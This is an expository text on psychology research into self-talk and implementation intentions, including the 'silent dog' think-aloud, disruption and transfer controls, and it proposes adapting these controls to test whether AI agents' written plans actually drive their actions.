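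In the experiments described so far, people used words, or were kept from using them, during the task itself. Research on implementation intentions covers plans that people state once and act on hours or weeks later. An implementation intention has the form "if X happens, I will do Y", such as "when I finish breakfast, I will take my pill". The psychologist Peter Gollwitzer distinguished it from a goal intention, which states only the aim.

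In an early experiment by Gollwitzer and Brandstätter (1997), students agreed to write a report on how they spent Christmas Eve and send it in soon afterwards. Some also wrote down when and where they would write it. About three quarters of these students wrote the report on time, compared with a third of the others. The experimenters decided who would make a plan, so the difference can't come from more conscientious students choosing to plan.

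Gollwitzer and Sheeran (2006) combined 94 independent tests of if-then plans and found an average effect of d = 0.65, where d is the difference between the group averages in standard deviations. If scores are normally distributed, the average person with an if-then plan does better than about 74% of people without one. Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer (2024) combined 642 tests and found effects from 0.27 to 0.66, depending on the kind of outcome. At 0.27, the average person with a plan does better than about 61% of people without one. Effects were larger when plans used the if-then form, when people strongly wanted to reach the goal, and when they had rehearsed the plan.

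These averages are probably higher than the effect of a plan in everyday life. Small studies with disappointing results often stay unpublished, and large field trials have found smaller effects. Milkman and colleagues (2011) sent a company's employees reminders about free flu vaccinations. Adding a prompt to write down a date and time raised the vaccination rate by 4.2 percentage points from 33.1%, or a d of about 0.1. Carrera and colleagues (2018) had some of the 877 gym members in their trial choose the days and times of their visits for the next two weeks. This had no effect on attendance, and the sample was large enough to rule out more than a small benefit.

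Publication bias would produce this kind of gap, but other factors may also contribute. Employees could ignore the prompt, and planning repeated gym visits may work differently from planning to do something once. Naming a time also isn't quite the same as linking a cue to an action.

Gollwitzer proposes that forming such a plan makes the person more alert to the cue and links the cue to the action, so that meeting the cue sets off the action with little further thought. The person who planned to take a pill after breakfast doesn't have to repeat the sentence at the table. Brandstätter, Lengfelder and Gollwitzer (2001) tested this by having people plan to respond especially fast to one number. The participants responded especially fast to it even when a second task kept them busy, as one would expect if the response took little deliberate effort.

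If this explanation is right, a stated plan can cause an action long after the person last put it into words. An experimenter who suppressed the person's inner speech at breakfast would find no effect and might wrongly conclude that the plan had done nothing. An experimenter who deletes an agent's plan late in a run could make the same mistake.

The mechanism doesn't carry over directly, because forming an intention changes a person's memory, while an agent has only its context. But if a line such as "if the test still fails, undo the edit" is still in the context, the agent may not need to repeat it in its step reasoning. The failing test could be enough to prompt the model to follow the instruction, and the trajectory would then show the agent undoing the edit without mentioning the plan.

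### When people explain their own actions

Asking people whether a plan mattered may not settle the question. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often can't accurately report what influenced their behaviour. In one of their experiments, 52 shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. When asked for their reasons, none of them mentioned position, and nearly all denied that it could have influenced them.

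Nisbett and Wilson also discussed an old experiment in which people had to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at once. The solution was to swing one cord like a pendulum. Many people found it soon after the experimenter casually brushed against a cord and set it moving, but most did not mention this when they explained how they got the idea. Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people in such cases pick a plausible cause for their behaviour, much as an outsider would, rather than observing the actual cause.

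Nisbett and Wilson's evidence concerns explanations given after the fact, not plans. Ericsson and Simon (1980) replied that people report more accurately when they say what they are thinking during a task than when they justify it later. A plan spoken in advance can also affect the action, which a later explanation cannot. But a person who says "I wrote the test because it was on my list" may be giving a reason that fits the action without having caused it. Psychologists who want to treat self-talk as a cause therefore look for evidence beyond the report itself, such as the three "silent dog" controls.

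## How to test whether self-talk controls action, in people and in agents

Hayes (1986) proposed these controls in *The Case of the Silent Dog*, a review of Ericsson and Simon's book on protocol analysis. In protocol analysis, people say what they are thinking while they do a task, and researchers transcribe and classify the remarks. The transcripts may show that people who make a certain kind of remark tend to act in a certain way. But Cabello and O'Hora (2002), in *Addressing the Limitations of Protocol Analysis*, point out that the talk may cause the action, the action may cause the talk, or something else may cause both.

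The name comes from "Silver Blaze", a Sherlock Holmes story in which a stable dog does not bark when someone takes a racehorse at night. Holmes concludes that the dog knew the person. Hayes's method also relies partly on something not happening, in this case a change in people's performance when they start talking aloud.

### The three controls

The think-aloud control compares people who do a task silently with people who do it while thinking aloud. If the silent group already give themselves the same instructions that the other group say aloud, the two groups should perform equally well.

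Performance would also stay the same if talk had nothing to do with the task. The disruption control therefore interferes with self-talk, as articulatory suppression does, and performance should now change. The disrupting task must not physically interfere with the main task. Cabello and O'Hora give the example that a person can press a button while reciting letters, but not while writing on paper. They tried many disrupting tasks and found that some hardly interrupted self-talk, while others prevented people from doing the main task properly. They settled on counting forwards and reciting the alphabet.

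For the transfer control, researchers give the recorded remarks to people who are new to the task. The newcomers' performance should change consistently and in line with the remarks.

Hayes, White and Bissett (1998), in *Protocol analysis and the "silent dog" method*, argue that some patterns of results can show unambiguously whether a person is following self-generated rules or has simply learned from the consequences of earlier actions. Their argument does not require the spoken words to match the silent ones. Cabello Luque and O'Hora (2016), in *Verbal Reports in the Experimental Analysis of Behavior*, explain that the method tests whether spoken and silent talk have the same function. This makes the method easier to apply to agents, because a written plan can affect an agent's actions without accurately reporting the model's internal computation.

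### What the possible results mean

If all three controls give the predicted results, researchers usually conclude that people's behaviour depends at least partly on rules they state to themselves, and that spoken and silent rules work the same way.

Sometimes talking aloud changes performance. Self-talk may still matter then, but the transcript is no longer a safe guide to what people tell themselves silently. Cabello and O'Hora say that in such cases the dog has "barked", and that researchers can infer nothing from the remarks.

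If neither talking aloud nor disruption makes a difference, self-talk is probably irrelevant to the task, or else the disrupting task was too easy to stop it. If disruption hurts performance but the recorded remarks do not affect newcomers, the remarks may be too abbreviated to help anyone but the speaker, as "Now this one" might be. The disrupting task may also have hurt performance by distracting people in general, not by stopping their self-talk.

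A successful transfer by itself shows only that the words can guide somebody. The person who first said them may not have used them.

Even if all three controls give the predicted results, the conclusion that self-talk controls action is less secure than Hayes and colleagues suggest. Suppose an experienced baker kneads by habit while describing the movements aloud. Talking doesn't change the bread, but reciting the alphabet makes it slightly worse because any second task is distracting. A beginner who hears the description makes better bread than one who doesn't. These results all match the predictions, even though the baker's talk only described the movements and didn't control them. A non-verbal second task of equal difficulty, such as foot tapping, would help to rule out distraction. A more direct test would be to change the baker's own instructions and see whether the movements changed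 too, but this is hard to do to a person without them noticing.

### Two hidden rules for pressing a key

In *Human Schedule Performance, Protocol Analysis, and the "Silent Dog" Methodology* (2004), Cabello, Luciano and colleagues had 12 students move a circle across a grid on a computer screen. Before each move, the students had to either press the space bar exactly eight times or wait at least three seconds and then press it once, depending on which rule was in force. Nothing on the screen showed which rule applied, so they had to work it out from whether the circle moved.

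Half of the students thought aloud and half worked silently. Within each half, three students also had to do short verbal tasks at set times, such as counting backwards, multiplying two numbers or spelling a word in reverse. Each student's score was the pressing rate under the eight-press rule divided by the sum of the rates under both rules. Equal rates give a score of 0.5, and a score closer to 1 means better adjustment. The individual scores follow.

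| | With disrupting tasks | Without disrupting tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking aloud | 0.49, 0.69, 0.87 | 0.81, 0.53, 0.83 |
| Silent | 0.48, 0.68, 0.58 | 0.82, 0.80, 0.47 |

Cabello and colleagues saw no obvious difference between the students who talked and those who were silent, and counted this as the result expected from the think-aloud control. But a small experiment can easily miss a real effect. The students who talked scored 0.06 higher on average, and a standard calculation from the scores in the table gives a 95% confidence interval from about −0.14 to 0.27. The upper end is as large as the average gap between students who adjusted to both rules and those who adjusted to only one, so these data cannot show that talking aloud made no difference.

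The disruption control has the opposite problem. Students given disrupting tasks scored 0.08 lower on average, barely more than the difference treated as no effect in the think-aloud comparison. The case for an effect rests on what happened during the disrupting tasks. One student, who had already learned both rules, made no correct moves under the eight-press rule while doing the verbal tasks, but did well between them. By the end of the study, the disruption no longer had a visible effect. The students may have come to rely less on words or become better at doing two things at once.

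The experiment had no foot-tapping condition. Also, one of the verbal tasks was to count forwards and backwards while pressing a key exactly eight times. This would interfere badly with counting the presses, the kind of self-talk that seemed to matter most.

Among the six students who thought aloud, those whose remarks were mostly counting tended to adjust better (a correlation of 0.757), while those who spent more time describing what was happening tended to adjust worse (−0.866). Cabello and colleagues report both correlations as significant, but with six people, the correlation for counting reaches the usual 5% threshold only in a one-sided test. They also found that students usually started counting before they mastered a rule, which makes it unlikely that success caused the counting. But realising that the number of presses matters might lead a student both to start counting and to press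 more accurately.

Remarks classified as planning, such as "I am going to push seven times", made up only 1% of what the highest-scoring student said, while counting made up 84%. On this task, self-talk probably helped people keep track of where they were more than it helped them decide what to do next.

Cabello and colleagues did not run the transfer control. They relied on earlier research in which people adapted better to timed rewards when someone encouraged them to count. *Effects of self-generated rules on the development of schedule-controlled behavior* (Rosenfarb, Newland and colleagues, 1992) had already come close to a transfer test with a similar pair of rules. Some students stated rules for themselves during the experiment, some received rules that other students had stated, and some had no rules. Rules of either kind helped students adjust at first, but made them slower to change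 their behaviour when the rewards stopped without warning. A stated rule can therefore keep influencing behaviour after it stops being useful, and an experiment that measures only success in a stable environment would miss this.

### Shopping, safety and daily living

Cabello Luque and O'Hora found six studies that explicitly used the silent dog method, including the one with the two hidden rules. Four of them ran all three controls, and all four reported the predicted results. These results are limited evidence because the studies were small, their procedures varied widely, and journals may be less interested in a study where the controls fail. Most of the researchers did only one such study before moving on to less laborious methods.

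In one of the four studies, people with developmental disabilities learned to shop by giving themselves instructions. They did as well when they said the instructions silently as when they said them aloud, but worse when they had to repeat random numbers. The researchers then successfully used the same instructions to teach other people to shop.

In the first experiment of another study in the review, on safety at work, people did an assembly task and also checked whether someone else was working safely. Thinking aloud did not change how safely they worked, but a distracting task did. In a second experiment, the researchers turned the safety remarks into a set of rules and gave these to new participants in place of the checking. The new participants then worked more safely. This supports the idea that checking other people leads workers to state rules that they then apply to themselves. However,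 advice such as "keep your back straight" would probably help a newcomer even if the person who first said it had never followed it.

The controls can also give a mixed result. *The role of overt and covert self-rules* (2008) describes adults with mild developmental disabilities who learned a multi-step daily living skill by stating a rule for each step. They learned it without any reward from the experimenter and could then use it in new situations. Their performance got worse when the researchers blocked rules they were saying aloud, but not when the researchers blocked rules they were supposed to be saying silently.

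Perhaps the participants no longer needed the rules once they stopped saying them aloud. Or they may have kept rehearsing them silently despite the blocking task, since an experimenter can't hear whether someone is still thinking in words. The same uncertainty arises when someone deletes an agent's plan and its behaviour doesn't change.

Thinking aloud can also affect performance. In experiments on equivalence classes, people learn that A goes with B and B with C, and researchers then test whether they match A with C without further training. *Verbal Mediation During Auditory Equivalence Class Formation Using Go/No-Go Successive Matching-to-Sample* reports that six of eight people passed this test with sounds. Only half had passed in the earlier study that it replicated, and the newer paper suggests that having to talk aloud may have interfered. Several other studies found no harm from talking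 aloud, though they used a different test format.

### A version for agents

The three controls suggest a test for written plans. The test is still a proposal, although researchers have run parts of it separately. The experimenter saves the agent's state just before it acts, then starts many runs from that point, changing only what the agent can read.

| Condition | What the agent can read when it starts to act |
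|---|---|
| Own plan | The task, the request for a plan, and the plan it wrote |
| No request | The task only |
| Removed | The same as "own plan", but without the plan |
| Filler | Neutral text of the same length in place of the plan |
| Shuffled | A plan that the same model wrote for a different task |
| Swapped | A plan for another route that is just as good |
| Transferred | The plan, given to a new run or a different model |

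Comparing "own plan" with "no request" corresponds to the think-aloud control. Hayes assumed that people might already be talking to themselves silently, and checked that speaking aloud did not disturb this. In that test, a difference would mean that the control had failed. There is no reason to assume that an agent has a silent plan that writing merely makes visible, so for an agent a difference would show the overall effect of asking for a plan.

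Removing an agent's plan corresponds to disrupting a person's self-talk. The filler condition tests whether merely having text in that position improves or otherwise changes the agent's behaviour. The shuffled condition uses text with the form and vocabulary of a real plan but the wrong content. If the agent behaves normally with a shuffled plan and differently with none, the form of the text matters more than its content. An agent may notice that a shuffled plan belongs to another task and write a new one, so the experimenter has to read what the agent writes next.

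The experimenter can also use the "no request" runs to measure how often an agent's behaviour matches a plan it cannot see, which is the baseline suggested earlier for self-written plans. This involves scoring the runs against a plan that the same model wrote for the same task in a separate run. The baseline has no exact human equivalent, because a person who writes a plan and hands it over still remembers it.

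Giving the plan to another run of the same model is a weak test, because the new run has the same tendencies and might have behaved that way without the plan. Giving it to a model with different tendencies is more informative. But like the original transfer control, this shows what effect a plan can have, not whether the agent that wrote it used it. For example, Paglieri and colleagues' game-playing agent could follow plans written by a person but completed only a fifth of its own. Replacing the agent's own plan with a different one is a more direct test of whether the agent uses its plan, because the same agent then faces the same task with different instructions.

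### How agents differ from people as test subjects

Experimenters can delete an agent's plan exactly and copy its run. With people, researchers need many participants or have to vary the order of the conditions, because each person has different abilities and learns from every attempt. Copies of an agent differ only in what the experimenter changes and in random sampling. Replay pairing uses this similarity, but to measure behaviour, each copy must choose its own actions.

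Large numbers of runs also help when a result depends on finding no difference. Suppose an agent succeeds in about 61% of runs both with and without its plan. With 200 independent runs in each condition, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would extend almost 10 percentage points either side of zero. Narrowing this to 5 points either side would take about 730 runs in each condition. The experimenter should decide beforehand how large a difference would matter, then show that the whole interval lies within that limit. Because runs on the same task tend to have similar results, the experiment should cover many tasks, and the calculation should allow for any repeated runs of the same task.

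One clear disadvantage of testing agents is that a deleted plan may reappear in their step reasoning, so the experimenter should at least report how often this happens. The model may also reconstruct the plan internally, where a text search can't find it, which is one reason to include the swapped condition.

If the context still contains the request for a plan but no plan follows it, the agent may write one immediately. To prevent this, the experimenter could fill the gap with a sentence saying that planning is complete, followed by facts about the task that the agent already has.

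### An example with two equal routes

Suppose an agent has to reach a goal by one of two routes, left or right, which are equally long and difficult. The experimenter collects tasks in which the agent planned to go left and runs them under three conditions.

| Condition | Runs in which the agent goes left (%) | Runs that succeed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Own plan (left) | 90 | 61 |
| Plan removed | 75 | 61 |
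| Plan swapped for one that goes right | 40 | 61 |

Adherence is 90%. Removing the plan changes the choice of route by 90 − 75 = 15 percentage points, and swapping it changes the choice by 90 − 40 = 50 points. Neither changes the success rate. Someone with only one of these results could report that the agent nearly always follows its plan, or that the plan has a modest effect, a large effect, or no effect.

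The agent follows its plan to go left in 90% of runs, mainly because it was inclined to go left anyway. Without a plan, it still goes left in 75% of runs, because whatever led it to plan that route also leads it to take it. Only the other 15 points depend on the plan.

Removing the plan has a small measured effect for the same reason. The plan can only change the agent's choice in runs where it would otherwise have gone right. These are a quarter of the total, so the effect could be at most 25 percentage points. If the agent went left 98% of the time without a plan, the effect could be at most 2 points, even if the agent obeyed its plan in every run.

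Swapping takes away the plan to go left and adds a plan to go right. The two changes add up:

90 − 40 = (90 − 75) + (75 − 40) = 15 + 35.

The plan to go right has more room to change the agent's behaviour, because it goes against the agent's inclination. A simple model makes this clearer. Let u be the share of runs in which the plan decides the route, and let b be the probability that the agent goes left in the other runs. Then

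P(left | do(left plan)) = u + (1 − u)b = 0.90,

P(left | do(right plan)) = (1 − u)b = 0.40.

Subtracting the second line from the first gives u = 0.50, so the plan determines the route in half of the runs. It follows that b = 0.80, so the model predicts that the agent will go left in 80% of runs without a plan and that removing the plan will have an effect of 10 points. The observed figures are 75% and 15 points. With 200 runs in each condition, chance could easily explain the mismatch. A larger experiment might show that the mismatch is real, perhaps because the agent follows a plan more often when it matches the route the agent would otherwise choose, or because removing the plan disrupts the agent's behaviour.

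The success rate stays at 61% because both routes are equally good, so it can't reveal the plan's effect on the route. It does show that the agent doesn't need a written plan to succeed on these tasks. If one route were blocked and only the plan contained that information, the agent would probably do much worse without the plan.

For a developer deciding whether to stop asking for plans, the most useful figures are those from removing the plan and from the runs without a request. The swap result is more useful to someone who reviews plans before approving them. If this user changes "left" to "right", the agent will go right in 60% of runs, compared with 25% without a plan, but it will not follow the edit in the other 40%.

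The example uses only tasks where the agent planned to go left. A real experiment should also swap plans in tasks where the agent planned to go right, because otherwise a general bias towards one side could look like agreement with the plan. Okcu and colleagues' grid-world agent had a strong bias of this kind. It would also be best to sample plans from the model for the same task until one goes the other way, and use that one as the replacement.

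### How to read the results

Other combinations of results are possible. This table gives the most likely interpretation of each and a way to check it.

| Result | Likely reading | Useful check |
|---|---|---|
| High adherence, no effect of removing or swapping | The plan is descriptive | See whether the agent noticed the swap and rejected it |
| High adherence, small effect of removing, large effect of swapping | The plan influences the agent, which would usually have done the same without it | Measure its preferences in runs without a request |
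| Large effects of both removing and swapping | The plan is load-bearing, and the agent does not reliably reconstruct it | Confirm that filler does not restore the behaviour |
| Removing hurts success, but filler or a shuffled plan restores it | Having some text there matters more than its content | Vary the length and form of the filler |
| No effect of removing, but the agent restates the plan | The agent may still need to state it | Delete each restatement |
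| Low adherence, large effect of swapping | The plan influences the agent, which then revises it or departs from it | Compare the runs step by step |
| Another model follows the plan, but swapping does not affect its author | The text can guide an agent, but its author does not rely on it | Try a swap with no obvious mistake or contradiction |
| Removing hurts success but leaves the route unchanged | The plan contains facts the agent needs | Supply the same facts without any steps |
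| The request for a plan helps, but removing the plan does no harm | The benefit comes from what the agent read or worked out while planning | Remove that material as well |

A long plan can produce several of these results at once, so the experimenter should test its choices separately instead of giving the whole plan one score.

The delay before the choice matters as well. In the two-route example, the agent might reach the fork immediately after writing the plan, and the result would then be weak evidence about whether the plan's influence lasts. The experimenter could put forks at steps 1, 10 and 40, with ordinary work in between that favours neither route. If swapping the plan changed the share of runs taking a given route by 50 percentage points at the first fork and by 5 at the last, the plan's influence would have faded even though its text was still in the context. If the effect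 was still about 50 points at step 40, the experimenter could run more trials with the plan deleted at step 39, to test whether the agent was rereading the plan or relying on something it had written since.
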